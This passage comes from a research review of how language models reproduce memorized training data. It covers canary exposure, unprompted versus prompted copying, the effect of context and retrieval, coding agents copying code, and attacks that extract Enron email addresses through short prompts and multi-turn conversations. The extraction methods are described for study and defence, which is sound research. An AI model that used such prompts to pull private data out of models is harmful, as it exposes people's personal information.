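A code ranked first has an exposure of 13.29, the maximum. A code halfway down the list, where a random guess would put it on average, has an exposure of about 1.

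When the training input showed the code, GPT-OSS-20B's median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after the model had trained on each canary 64 times, but it reached the maximum by 16 repetitions when the input hid the code. The researchers also tested the model trained with visible codes on inputs that contained a different code, and it copied the new code every time. It had learned to copy the code from the input but had not linked it to the customer.

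Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots, showed a similar pattern when it had to type a reference code that was either visible in the screenshot or masked. Its median exposure was only 1.39 after 128 repetitions when the codes were visible, but reached the maximum after four repetitions when they were masked.

This is probably because the model had little to learn when the code was visible. Training changes a model in proportion to how badly it predicts the response, and a model that can already copy predicts a visible code almost perfectly. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that a model that had not yet learned to copy might memorize visible codes too.

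In some runs, the input contained the secret code in encoded form, either in binary or as a list of fruits that stood for the digits. Exposure in these runs was usually between the levels for visible and hidden codes, even though the input fully determined the answer.

Two Qwen3 models that had trained 64 times on each encoded canary could give the correct code for all 64 encoded inputs from training, but they had mostly memorized which code went with which input. When the researchers gave them 256 new codes in binary, neither model got any entirely right, although they usually got the first digit. With fruit codes, one model got four of the 256 right and the other got five. So even when a prompt makes the answer possible to work out, a correct answer doesn't prove that the model worked it out rather than recalled it. Distinguishing the two requires a test with new values.

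Hidden codes also gave the clearest exact recall. In an email-rewriting task, every Qwen3 model trained 64 times on canaries with hidden codes recovered all 64 codes when prompted for them. Models trained on visible or encoded versions recovered none once the input no longer contained the code.

These experiments fine-tuned models on invented codes, and Schwarzschild and colleagues warn against treating the low exposure of visible secrets as a general guarantee of privacy. Other prompts might still extract the codes. The results also depended on what else was in the training data. In the screenshot task, adding other canaries that were repeated more often raised the median exposure of codes the model had trained on twice from 9.97 to the maximum of 14.29.

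The difference between visible and hidden secrets may also apply to email addresses in ordinary training text, but the study did not test this. A base model training on a web page has to predict every token, including the first mention of each detail. If Maria Fernandez's name comes just before her address, the part before the @ sign is like a visible code, and the model has little need to memorize it. If the page has not yet mentioned her employer, the domain is more like a hidden code. Her phone number is also like a hidden code, because the model could predict it only by memorizing it.

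## Empty, generic, specific and matching prompts compared on the same models

Most experiments on this question tested only one kind of prompt, and they differed in which models they used and how they counted copies. Lee and colleagues prompted the same models with and without training text, but scored the two cases differently. To find out whether sparse prompts systematically bring out memorized defaults, researchers have to keep the model, the training data and the measure fixed and change only the prompt.

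In an early comparison, *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) had Pythia 12B write 1,000-token documents after the first 0, 1, 10 or 100 tokens of a training document. At every token, they measured the longest run of text ending there that also occurs anywhere in the Pile. The average run was 6.2 tokens with no prompt, 5.8 after one token, 6.2 after ten and 7.6 after 100. Text that people wrote after the Pile's creation averaged 4.7. By this measure the prompt hardly mattered, but one copied passage has little effect on an average over 1,000 tokens.

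### Five kinds of prompt

Barmina and colleagues ran a fuller comparison in 2026, called PropMe, on three base models whose complete training data is public. Comma has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens from Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma trained on another 30 billion tokens, two-thirds from Dynaword, a collection of Danish text, and the rest from Common Pile. OLMo 3 32B comes from a different developer and was trained on Dolma 3, about 6 trillion tokens of mostly web text. Because DFM Decoder was trained on two collections, the comparison covered four pairs of model and data.

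The researchers gave each model five kinds of prompt. The empty prompt was only the marker that starts or separates documents. The one-word prompt added a common word such as "The". The generic prompts came from Tatoeba, an online collection of volunteer-written sentences, and the specific ones from sources such as newer Wikipedia articles. The matching prompts were the first 50 tokens of randomly chosen training documents.

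The specific prompts were still fairly general. They averaged 13 to 15 tokens, and none named a particular document. By an embedding measure, they were only slightly closer to the training data than the generic prompts (0.485 against 0.463 for Common Pile, where real training sentences scored 0.517).

For each pair and each kind of prompt, Barmina and colleagues sampled 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens. When the prompts were sentences to continue, they used 1,000 prompts and sampled ten outputs from each. They searched the full training data for every output and counted the outputs with a long match, excluding loops that repeat one phrase. Chance matches of that length should be rare, since Cooper and colleagues' model almost never completed unseen 50-token passages. The generic and specific prompts never shared more than 49 tokens with the training data.

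### How often each prompt led to a long match

The table shows the share of outputs that contained a long match.

| Model and training data searched | No prompt | One common word | Generic | Specific | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 17.7% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 13.6% |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 1.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 11.4% |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 11.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 10.1% |
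| OLMo 3 32B, Dolma 3 | 41.4% | 8.6% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 9.0% |

With no prompt, Comma and OLMo 3 copied clearly more often than with matching prompts, and DFM Decoder copied Danish text about equally often in both cases. So sparse prompts bring out memorized text in these models, at rates that a test with matching prompts would not predict.

Prompt length doesn't explain the pattern. The generic sentences, at about 12 tokens, were longer than the empty prompt and shorter than the 50-token prefixes, yet they led to by far the fewest copies. *Mimir* (2026), which covers a model with under 2 billion parameters, reports only two long matches from the same test with generic prompts.

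In three of the four pairs, even one common word greatly reduced copying, probably because the word rules out many of the texts the model would otherwise have started. For example, few source files begin with "The", and a code classifier flagged 82% of OLMo 3's outputs with no prompt but only 11% after a common word.

Specific prompts led to more long matches than generic ones in all four pairs, although the two sets of prompts differed little. Repeating a prompt also raises the chance of a long match. When each prompt was run ten times, at least one output contained a long match for 3.3% to 7.2% of generic prompts, 10.7% to 16.2% of specific prompts and 21.1% to 35.9% of matching prompts.

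### The model that answered in Danish

The one exception to the general pattern is that DFM Decoder rarely copied Common Pile without a prompt. Its unprompted outputs were mostly in Danish, while Common Pile is in English. Of those outputs, 11% contained a long match with the Danish collection and 1.9% contained one with Common Pile. When the prompt was an English word, the Common Pile rate rose to 6.5%.

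The Danish training changed what the model generated by default but removed little of what it had memorized. Given matching prompts from Common Pile, DFM Decoder still produced long matches in 11.4% of outputs, compared with 13.6% for Comma. Sampling it only without a prompt would have greatly underestimated how much English text it could still reproduce.

### Scoring propensity against capability

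Barmina and colleagues distinguish a model's capability to reproduce training data, which shows when a prompt is designed to elicit it, from its propensity to do so under other prompts. They combine the two in one score. If $f_p$ is the rate of reproduction under a propensity prompt and $f_c$ the rate under the capability test, here the matching prompts, then

$$\text{PM} = \frac{f_p}{f_p + f_c}$$

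A score of 0.5 means that the model reproduces equally often both ways. For OLMo 3's long matches with no prompt, the score is

$$\frac{41.4}{41.4 + 9.0} = 0.82$$

The same model scores about 0.08 with generic prompts and 0.16 with specific ones. Across all four pairs, the generic and specific scores lie between 0.035 and 0.22.

The score depends only on the ratio of the two copying rates, so it doesn't measure how much a model copies. A model that copies in 0.2% of outputs under both kinds of prompt scores 0.5, and so does one that copies in 20%. The score is also unstable when both rates are small. In an example from Barmina and colleagues, rates of 0.2% and 0.4% produce a score of 0.33, and raising the first rate to 0.3% produces 0.43. They therefore advise always reporting the two rates with the score.

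The choice of measure can reverse the result. When the researchers counted only outputs copied from beginning to end, these made up 0.07% of OLMo 3's outputs with no prompt and 0.29% with matching prompts, which gives a score of 0.19. The model started copying much more often with no prompt than with matching prompts, but it rarely continued for the whole output.

"Capability" also overstates what the test measures. Finding a real upper limit would require longer prefixes and a search for the documents the model has memorized best, which would raise $f_c$ and lower every score without any change to the model. The 0.82 is best taken as a warning that a developer who tested OLMo 3 only with 50-token prefixes from random documents would underestimate how often it copies on its own.

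### What the models copied

Barmina and colleagues had the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 sort 100 matched outputs for each setting by content, mostly the longest ones, and checked its work. With no prompt, about half of Comma's long matches were licences and code, and much of the rest came from templated web pages. For OLMo 3, 72 of 100 were code, including many coding exercises. DFM Decoder reproduced formulaic notices from Danish newspapers of the 18th and 19th centuries, such as auction announcements and summonses to the heirs of an estate.

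When prompted with an academic sentence, a model often moved on to an open-access licence notice, which is boilerplate in academic papers. Generic sentences led to Bible passages, reading-comprehension exercises or repetitive loops.

Much of OLMo 3's high rate with no prompt comes from its tendency to write code, similar to the topical tendencies Kwon and Zou found in other models. When Barmina and colleagues excluded code-like outputs, its rate with no prompt fell from 41.4% to 8.7%, compared with 6.3% with matching prompts. The corresponding rates were 10.7% and 7.9% for Comma, and 11.5% and 10.2% for DFM Decoder's Danish text. So these models still reproduce ordinary prose at least as often with no prompt as with 50 matching tokens, but the difference is modest.

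### A corpus of 1,000 files

A simple predictor shows how both findings about context can hold for the same model. Suppose the training data consists of 1,000 files, of which 400 open with the same licence and the other 600 are all different. The predictor picks a random file that contains the prompt and copies the text that follows the prompt in that file.

| Prompt | Files that contain it | Chance of the licence | Chance of one particular file |
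|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 40% | 0.1% |
| A line shared by 50 files without the licence | 50 | 0% | 2% |
| A line that occurs only in that file | 1 | 0% | 100% |

Ziegler, at GitHub, concluded that a model reproduces training data most when it has no context, and Carlini and colleagues concluded that it reproduces more when the prompt contains more matching text. Both conclusions are right, the first for licences and the second for a particular file. A model with no context defaults to a licence because licences are common, and each line added to the prompt rules out files until only one is left.

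The empty prompt also works like a very short matching prompt, as an empty file may have done for Copilot. This may explain the dip in the middle of Barmina and colleagues' results. An empty prompt and a 50-token prefix both match the start of training documents, but an everyday sentence that appears nowhere in the data does not, so the model would have nothing to copy after it.

With matching prompts, 9.0% to 13.6% of outputs contained a long match, but only 1.0% to 2.2% gave the 50 tokens that came next in the document. Barmina and colleagues conclude that most of the long matches came from other documents. The toy corpus in the table shows how this can happen. A prompt that 50 files share always leads to a copy, but the copy comes from the right file only once in 50 tries.

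Correct continuations came mostly from repeated text. For Comma, 938 of the 1,000 tested passages occurred only once in the training data, and the model continued these correctly in 0.9% of outputs. Another 26 occurred at least ten times, and the model continued those correctly in 48.5% of outputs.

### Where real models depart from the toy

The toy predictor always copies something, whereas a real model mostly writes new text. The table therefore explains which memorized text comes out, but not how often, so it can't explain why Comma recites memorized text in 17.7% of its unprompted outputs.

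Real models also favour repeated text far more strongly than the toy does. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, counted how often each 100-character string occurred in the training data and how often models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters generated it without a prompt. Their baseline, a model with "perfect memorization", samples from its training data exactly as the toy does, so it generates a string with ten copies ten times as often as a string with one. The real models generated it about 1,000 times as often.

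All the models fell far short of perfect memorization, especially of text without duplicates. The steep relation between duplication and reproduction held across string lengths, model sizes and several sampling methods. A licence repeated in a real corpus therefore crowds rare files out of a model's output much more than its share of the data would suggest.

Kandpal and colleagues then compared two models that Lee and colleagues had trained, one on the original C4 and one on C4 with repeated spans removed. In a million unprompted samples from each, the first generated 1,427,212 different 400-character strings from its training data and the second 68,090, about 20 times fewer. Removing duplicates thus greatly reduces the memorized text a model generates without a prompt, but doesn't eliminate it.

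Part of the preference for common text can come from the sampling settings. Barmina and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which raises each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results, so that likely tokens become likelier still. Suppose that all the different texts in the toy corpus part ways at their first token. The licence's chance then becomes

$$\frac{0.4^{1/0.7}}{0.4^{1/0.7} + 600 \times 0.001^{1/0.7}} \approx \frac{0.270}{0.270 + 0.031} \approx 0.90$$

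The licence's share goes from 40% to 90%, and each of the 600 other files drops from 0.1% to about 0.02%. Merrill and colleagues saw the effect in a real model, Pythia 12B. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.5, the average matching run in its unprompted output grew from 6.2 to 14.2 tokens. The rates that Barmina and colleagues report for unprompted output would therefore probably be lower at a temperature of 1. But temperature can't be the whole explanation, because Kandpal and colleagues found the steep relation even with plain random sampling.

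The toy predictor also doesn't account for training order, which matters in real models. Danish text made up about 1% of the tokens DFM Decoder was trained on, so a predictor that copies by frequency would write Danish about 1% of the time. But DFM Decoder wrote mostly Danish, presumably because it was trained on that text last.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models and inserted passages into the training data at different times. Models given the passages only in the first quarter of training had not memorized them by the end. Models given them only in the last quarter memorized more than a model given them throughout. A model's default output therefore depends on when a text appeared in training as well as how often.

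### Text that occurs only once

Unprompted copying would be mostly harmless if duplication fully explained it, because widely repeated text is seldom private. To check whether it does, Barmina and colleagues counted how often the first 50 tokens of each long match occur in the training data, then kept only the matches that occur exactly once.

For Comma, 6.6% of unprompted outputs contained such a match, compared with 5.1% after matching prompts. For DFM Decoder's Danish text, the figures were 4.6% and 3.8%. The difference is statistically clear only for Comma. Neither model recited one-off text noticeably more often with a matching prompt than without a prompt.

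The other two pairs look different. DFM Decoder produced text that appears only once in Common Pile in 0.7% of unprompted outputs and 3.9% of outputs after matching prompts, as one would expect from a model that writes Danish. For OLMo 3, the rate was 0.4% in both cases, because Dolma 3 often contains several almost identical documents next to each other. If passages with fewer than ten copies are counted instead, OLMo 3's rates were 30.0% unprompted and 4.4% after matching prompts.

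Barmina and colleagues' result and Kandpal and colleagues' finding that models very rarely regenerate text that occurs once can both be right, because the two studies measured different things. Kandpal and colleagues measured the chance of generating a particular string, whereas Barmina and colleagues measured the chance that an output contains at least one such string. In the toy corpus, each of the 600 unlicensed files has only a 0.1% chance of being generated with no prompt, but together they make up 60% of the output. Similarly, a model that has learned hundreds of billions of tokens can recite some rare passage fairly often while being very unlikely to recite any particular one.

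The one-off matches may also be less rare than they look. The count includes only exact copies of 50 tokens, and a newspaper notice or a page from a template may have hundreds of near-copies that differ in a name or a date. Liu and colleagues' filter for exact copies missed near-duplicates in the same way. Barmina and colleagues did not repeat their count with near-copies, so it is unknown how many of these matches would still be one-offs.

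### Ordinary requests to chat models

People rarely send a chat model an empty prompt or the first 50 tokens of a web page. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested ordinary requests. They wrote or collected 3,696 prompts for 15 tasks, such as writing a travel blog post, a film review, a tutorial or a satire about bad coffee, and sent them to GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models from 2024.

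Since the companies keep their training data secret, Aerni and colleagues instead searched 10 terabytes of web text from before March 2022. They measured the share of each answer that fell within strings of at least 50 characters found word for word in that text. They did not count phrases that an answer repeated from the prompt.

On average, 7% to 15% of the text was part of such a string, depending on the model. The share was similar in two collections of real conversations with older models. These figures are higher than those of Barmina and colleagues, but they count shorter matches. Fifty characters is eight or nine words, and a 50-token match is three or four times as long. Some of the strings were distinctive, while others were stock phrases such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse".

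Longer copies were much rarer. About 2.5% of answers contained a copied string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. A 50-token match is longer than 100 characters, so the rate of such matches must have been below 2.5%. That is roughly in line with the 0.4% to 2.8% that Barmina and colleagues found for generic and specific sentences, but the true rate could be higher because the web collection misses newer and private training data.

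Aerni and colleagues ran two controls. First, they asked models for news articles about real events from before and after each model's training cutoff. The share of copied text was almost twice as high for events before the cutoff, so roughly half of that overlap would have appeared without training on reports of the events. Second, they compared the models with people who had written stories, reviews and explanations on the same subjects. Half or more of the human texts contained no copied string, whereas the median share for some models was as high as 7.5%. Film reviews were the exception, with an average human share over 7%, because some reviewers had plagiarized others.

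Explanatory writing overlapped with the web three to ten times as much as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles overlapped most, at over 27%. A request for an article on black holes led Claude 3 Opus to reproduce 1,170 characters of Wikipedia, and a request for a tutorial on the Nginx web server led Claude 3 Haiku to reproduce 1,024 characters of code. Six of the nine longest copies contained code, although no prompt explicitly asked for any. Requests for an article or tutorial like these name a subject with few standard texts, so they probably narrow the possible outputs, much as a line shared by a few files does in the toy corpus.

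When Aerni and colleagues told the models not to reproduce existing text, the average overlap for Llama 3.1 models fell from about 16% to about 6%. Some answers still contained copied strings of 600 to 700 characters.

### What remains untested

Barmina and colleagues tested only base models and warn against applying their results to post-trained ones. Post-training could make a model more or less likely to reproduce training data. It teaches a model to answer an empty message with a question, but it also adds new training data that a sparse prompt can elicit, as Barbero and colleagues' experiment with chat markers suggests. Aerni and colleagues tested chat models but could not see the training data and did not try matching prompts.

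The prompts also omit a case between the specific sentences and the exact prefixes, in which a user names an article's title and author or describes its content without quoting it. Wei and colleagues offer some evidence about this kind of prompt. They planted invented biographies in the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model, with details such as a birthplace, a university and a random identifier. When the biography occurred 16 times and the prompt contained all the text before the missing detail, the model almost always gave the right detail. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the person's name.

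GitHub also observed that Copilot rarely quotes inside existing applications, and no one has yet tested that either. Barmina and colleagues' unfamiliar prompts were single sentences, but a programmer's file can contain thousands of tokens of text that occurs nowhere in the training data. Their results don't show whether copying keeps falling as the amount of unfamiliar text grows.

A decisive experiment would start from models like those in *Hubble*. Wei and colleagues inserted each passage into the training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random, so researchers know exactly how often it appears. The passages inserted zero times could serve as non-members in the matched comparison that Cooper and colleagues recommend. Researchers could calculate each passage's probability after no prompt, an everyday sentence, its title and author, a long unfamiliar file, and its own opening.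 This would avoid generating the millions of samples needed to produce a rare passage by chance.

One part of the question can't be tested on the existing models, because Wei and colleagues inserted every passage as a separate document. A new training run would have to place half of the passages in the middle of longer documents. If an empty context itself makes a model more likely to produce familiar text, those passages should also be more probable after an empty prompt than after a long unfamiliar one. If this is true only of passages that open a document, then Copilot's licences were mostly predictions of what usually comes first in a file. Repeating the test after post-training would show whether the result also holds for the models people use.

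## What other text in the prompt does to recall

GitHub said in 2023 that Copilot rarely quotes training data inside existing applications because its suggestions are "heavily biased toward the prompt". In a large project, it therefore writes code that fits the surrounding code. If this is right, adding unrelated text to a prompt should make quoting less likely.

Other text in the prompt can clearly reduce a model's copying of memorized defaults. In Barmina and colleagues' comparison, an everyday sentence prevented most of the copying that occurred with no prompt. The effect is less obvious when the prompt also contains the start of a memorized passage, because that prefix makes the passage more likely and the other text may not.

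### The same prefix with a document in front of it

Satvaty and colleagues tested this on 50,000 passages drawn at random from the Pile's web text, using post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Falcon 7B. Each passage had a prefix of 32, 64 or 128 tokens and a suffix of 32 tokens. They calculated the probability of the suffix given the prefix alone, and again with a relevant or an irrelevant document before the prefix. The documents came from a collection of about 68,000 encyclopedia articles, biomedical abstracts and question-and-answer pages. A search tool picked the closest document to the prefix as the relevant one and the most distant as the irrelevant one.

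They counted a suffix $s$ as exposed after a document $c$ and a prefix $p$ if

$$\ln P(s \mid c, p) > -16$$

This threshold corresponds to a probability of about one in nine million, or an average of 61% per token. An attacker would need roughly six million samples for an even chance of seeing such a suffix. The threshold is deliberately lenient to include weakly memorized passages, where context should matter most. Stricter and looser thresholds, from -10 to -22, gave the same overall pattern.

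The overlap in the table is the number of passages exposed both with and without the relevant document, divided by the number exposed in at least one of the two cases. The last two columns can be calculated from the counts and the overlap.

| Model | Prefix tokens | Exposed, prefix alone | Exposed after relevant document | Overlap | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 116 | 95 | 0.715 | 28 | 7 |
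| Llama 3 8B | 64 | 384 | 387 | 0.880 | 23 | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128 | 659 | 672 | 0.912 | 24 | 37 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 87 | 74 | 0.677 | 22 | 9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64 | 325 | 317 | 0.840 | 32 | 24 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 128 | 582 | 592 | 0.912 | 22 | 32 |
| Falcon 7B | 32 | 44 | 44 | 0.725 | 7 | 7 |
| Falcon 7B | 64 | 285 | 279 | 0.905 | 17 | 11 |
| Falcon 7B | 128 | 571 | 567 | 0.952 | 16 | 12 |

Irrelevant documents gave similar overlaps, from 0.64 to 0.73 with the shortest prefixes and from 0.91 to 0.95 with the longest.

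Satvaty and colleagues divide the exposed passages into a core that stays exposed in every context and a boundary that is exposed only in some. Passages close to the threshold changed status most often, and those far from it almost never did. The core grew as the prefix got longer, which fits the general finding that models reproduce more training data when given longer matching prompts.

Their conclusion that context suppresses exposure more often than it enables it holds for 32-token prefixes, where a relevant document removed 57 exposures across the three models and added 23. It does not hold for 128-token prefixes, where a relevant document removed 62 and added 81. With a reasonably long prefix, then, one extra document changes which passages are exposed but hardly changes how many.

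### Any text or relevant text

To find out whether the content of the document matters, Satvaty and colleagues split its effect into two parts. $G$ is the change in log-probability from adding an irrelevant document, and $S$ is the further change from replacing it with a relevant one:

$$G = \ln P(s \mid c_{\text{irr}}, p) - \ln P(s \mid p)$$

$$S = \ln P(s \mid c_{\text{rel}}, p) - \ln P(s \mid c_{\text{irr}}, p)$$

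The table gives the medians for passages at or near exposure.

| Model | Prefix tokens | Median $G$ | Median $S$ | Passages with negative $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | -0.34 | -1.24 | 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64 | -0.06 | -0.12 | 59.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128 | -0.03 | -0.04 | 57.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | -0.23 | -0.75 | 62.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64 | -0.06 | 0.06 | 47.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 128 | -0.01 | 0.01 | 47.3% |
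| Falcon 7B | 32 | -1.02 | -0.64 | 60.9% |
| Falcon 7B | 64 | 0.10 | -0.13 | 56.1% |
| Falcon 7B | 128 | 0.19 | -0.06 | 54.3% |

With a 32-token prefix, Llama was typically only 29% as likely to produce the suffix when the prompt contained a relevant document as when it contained an irrelevant one (median $S = -1.24$; $e^{-1.24} \approx 0.29$). With a 128-token prefix, the figure was 96%. Relevant text may suppress recall more because it offers the model a plausible alternative continuation on the same subject, though the experiment doesn't test this. Framing the prompt with a fixed instruction also weakened the effect, raising the 32-token figure to 79% (median $S = -0.24$).

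Some passages changed far more than the average. Llama gave one piece of Yellow Pages boilerplate a probability of about one in 17 after its prefix alone, far above the threshold, but practically zero when a retrieved document was added. A test with the prefix alone would have missed the opening of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn," whose probability rose from one in 1.7 billion to about one in 6,700 when the retrieved text included a question about words for people who love silence.

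However, not every exposed passage is memorized. In one example that became exposed only with a document, the suffix continues a numbered sequence of empty objects in a PDF file. In another, it repeats a forum post that already appears in the prefix. A model could write both without having seen them before. Satvaty and colleagues had no comparison set of text from outside the training data. They also drew the passages from the Pile instead of each model's own training data, reasoning that all three model families trained on web text from Common Crawl. Their counts are therefore better evidence of how context changes a suffix's probability than of how much the models have memorized.

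### What a chat template does to the test

These figures all come from plain text, with the suffix directly after the prefix, even though the models are built for chat. Putting the prefix inside a chat template sharply reduced measured memorization in every model and at every prefix length. The drop was much larger than any effect of the added documents.

A chat template puts markers between the prefix and the suffix. In the training data the suffix followed the prefix immediately, so the templated test measures recall of a sequence that never occurred there. Chat markers alone can lead a model to reproduce post-training examples, but here they interrupt a web page. Satvaty and colleagues therefore treat the templated version as a different test and leave it out of their main results, because including it would have kept them from separating the effect of the documents from the effect of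 the format.

That is a reasonable choice for studying what a model has stored, but it means the persistent core does not show what a user of a chat product would see. Someone who pastes the start of an article into a chat window cannot leave out the template.

### Why retrieval reduced leakage in an earlier test

Many products search a document collection for text related to a user's request and add it to the prompt, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, found that this greatly reduced leakage of training data from GPT-Neo 1.3B. They used two attacks that targeted the Enron emails in the model's training data. One used 5,000 short prompts such as "Please email me at". The other gave the model the first 100 tokens of each of 1,000 emails and counted a success if the output's ROUGE-L score against the true continuation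 exceeded 0.5.

| Text added before the prompt | Email addresses from short prompts | Emails reconstructed from prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 213 |
| 50 tokens of random characters | 62 | 211 |
| An instruction to protect private data | 252 | 203 |
| Retrieved medical dialogues | 2 | 34 |
| Retrieved Wikipedia text | 2 | 70 |
| Retrieved emails from another collection | 4 | 33 |

Zeng and colleagues suggest that a model given outside text relies more on that text and less on its training data. With the other email collection, the short prompts did produce contact details, but many of them (20 addresses and 65 phone numbers) came from the retrieved emails.

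The short prompts here are the closest to GitHub's situation. A phrase like "Please email me at" contains little information about its target, and the model mostly completes it with memorized default addresses. Adding two passages about something else gives the model other text to continue, and the defaults nearly disappear.

The prefix results are harder to reconcile with Satvaty and colleagues' stable core. Part of the gap comes from what each group counted. If a document cuts a suffix's probability from 50% to 1%, the suffix will usually disappear from Zeng and colleagues' output, but it is still nearly 90,000 times more probable than the -16 threshold requires. Satvaty and colleagues also suggest that retrieval lowers the total by removing boundary cases while the core remains, but their own counts support this only for 32-token prefixes, and Zeng and colleagues used 100-token prefixes.

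The different thresholds can't explain everything either, since with 64 or 128 tokens the probability of the typical suffix in the newer study barely changed. The model and the text most likely account for the rest. GPT-Neo 1.3B is far smaller than the newer models and probably memorized many of the emails only weakly, so more of them would have been near the boundary. Nobody has tested this by scoring the same Enron passages with both methods.

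### Conversations that keep their history

In a chat, the prompt also includes everything said so far. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, ran ten-turn conversations with GPT-J 6B and two Pythia models, with and without retrieved Wikipedia passages. The attacker opened with the first twelve words of a real Enron email and continued with fixed phrases such as "Please call me at". An address or phone number counted only if it was not already in the model's input, which excluded 29% to 53% of raw matches.

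When the system cleared the history before each turn, retrieval cut disclosure by 74% to 83%. Random Wikipedia passages of the same length produced 91% to 99.5% of that reduction, so the relevance of the passages hardly mattered. This is consistent with the weak effect of random characters on Zeng and colleagues' prefixes, because 240 words of ordinary prose are a much stronger distraction than 50 tokens of noise, and Khaderi and colleagues' later prompts were short phrases.

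When the system kept the history, retrieval cut disclosure by only 26% to 38%. With retrieval switched on, Pythia 12B disclosed an average of 0.33 items per conversation with the history cleared, 1.45 with one previous turn kept, and 1.16 with all previous turns kept. The history in this case is probably related to the training data, since it contains the Enron header or the model's own replies in the style of Enron emails, and these continue to prompt the model to draw on that data.

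The model may have guessed some of the disclosed items. With retrieval and full history, 82% to 87% of the counted addresses ended in enron.com, and the history gives the model more names to build them from. Khaderi and colleagues removed every address the model could have assembled from words in the prompt, and full history still multiplied disclosure by 3.6 to 4.4.

### Larger models, longer passages and code

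Satvaty and colleagues tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 32-token suffixes, with a single added document, and did not test code. They argue that larger models would change the amount of memorization but not the pattern. Suffix length could matter more than model size. If added text lowers the probability of each token by 2%, a 32-token suffix becomes about half as probable, but a 500-token one becomes about 24,000 times less probable. The effect on each token might fade, though, as the matching text in the context grows.

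Coding agents, which write and test code over many steps, provide some indirect evidence about large models and long sessions. In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a written specification and an empty workspace and asked them to build a whole program modelled on a public project. They measured the share of 12-token sequences in the new code that also occurred in the original. Claude Fable 5 exceeded 50% on 30 of 186 tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 25 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 24. Eight of the other models never did, so the high scores are unlikely to be a coincidence.

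Claude Opus 5 wrote an average of 263,000 tokens per task, so long sessions full of a model's own work do not rule out extensive copying. But the specification described the target, and any code the agent had already copied would have served as a longer matching prompt. By contrast, *RecreationWorld* (2026) reports only small overlaps in exact lines when four models rebuilt existing applications.

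Evidence from existing repositories is mixed. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared successful agent solutions with the code that developers had merged and found no cluster of near-identical copies. This is limited support for GitHub's claim, because one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, also didn't exceed 50% on any of Ding and colleagues' tasks. Its low score inside a repository may reflect the model and not the context.

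*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite of what GitHub's account predicts. When agents with access to the whole repository repaired known security flaws in C and C++ projects, an average of 25% of their patches closely resembled the developers' own. The share was lower when the underlying models saw only the local code. Shen and colleagues suggest that the richer context helps the models recall the original fix. But the agents could also run the program and test their repairs, which would lead them to the same fix without recall, particularly when the fix is a single bounds check. The context also came from the same public project as the fix, as in Colombo and colleagues' experiment with Java classes, so it wasn't unfamiliar code.

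The mechanism GitHub describes appears in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026). Agents working in public C and C++ projects tended to imitate the insecure code around them, even though they may have been familiar with the original code. In one model, GLM 5.3, 64% of the reasoning traces included statements that it remembered the project's code, but the researchers couldn't check whether those memories were accurate.

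### How to test GitHub's claim directly

According to its documentation, GitHub logs matches with public code when a programmer accepts an inline suggestion and when its coding agent writes matching code. If it published the match rate by the amount of code before the suggestion, readers could see whether the pattern from 2023 still holds, but not whether the pattern comes from the lack of context or from the position in the file.

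Researchers could test this with a code model whose training data is searchable and a set of projects written after its training ended. At each of thousands of points in those projects, the model would write the next 200 tokens three times: once after all the preceding code, once after only the last few lines, and once after those same lines with the earlier code replaced by an equal amount from another new project. The researchers would then count the long matches with the training data in each condition.

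If GitHub is right, copying should fall as the model sees more of the project. If Copilot's recitations came only from what files usually contain at the start, the amount of context should make little difference in the middle of a file. The condition with another project's code would show whether copying falls only when the model sees code it can imitate, or when it sees any code. As a control, the researchers could run the same prompts on a reference model, as Meeus and colleagues did.

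The same projects could also be used to test how unfamiliar code before a matching prefix affects recall. Researchers would place the opening of a memorized function after 0, 1,000 or 30,000 tokens of a new project and calculate the probability the model assigns to the function's next 50 and 500 tokens. If the core that Satvaty and colleagues found in web text also exists in code, a programmer who types the first lines of a well-known function deep inside a private project would probably still get the rest.

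## What an extraction attack can get without the original text

Unlike a programmer who types the first lines of a well-known function, most attackers don't already have part of the text they want. They may know nothing about what the training data contains, or only a subject, a title or a few facts about a person. What they know affects how much text they can get and, even more, whether they can choose which text they get.

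### No knowledge of the data

Carlini and colleagues confirmed only about 600 memorized examples in their 2020 attack on GPT-2, but later prefix tests suggested that many models had memorized around 1% of their training data. Nasr and colleagues saw two possible reasons for the gap. An attacker's prompts may bring out far less training data than prompts copied from that data, or the 2020 attack may have produced plenty of training data, but the researchers confirmed only a little of it because they had to check candidates by hand.

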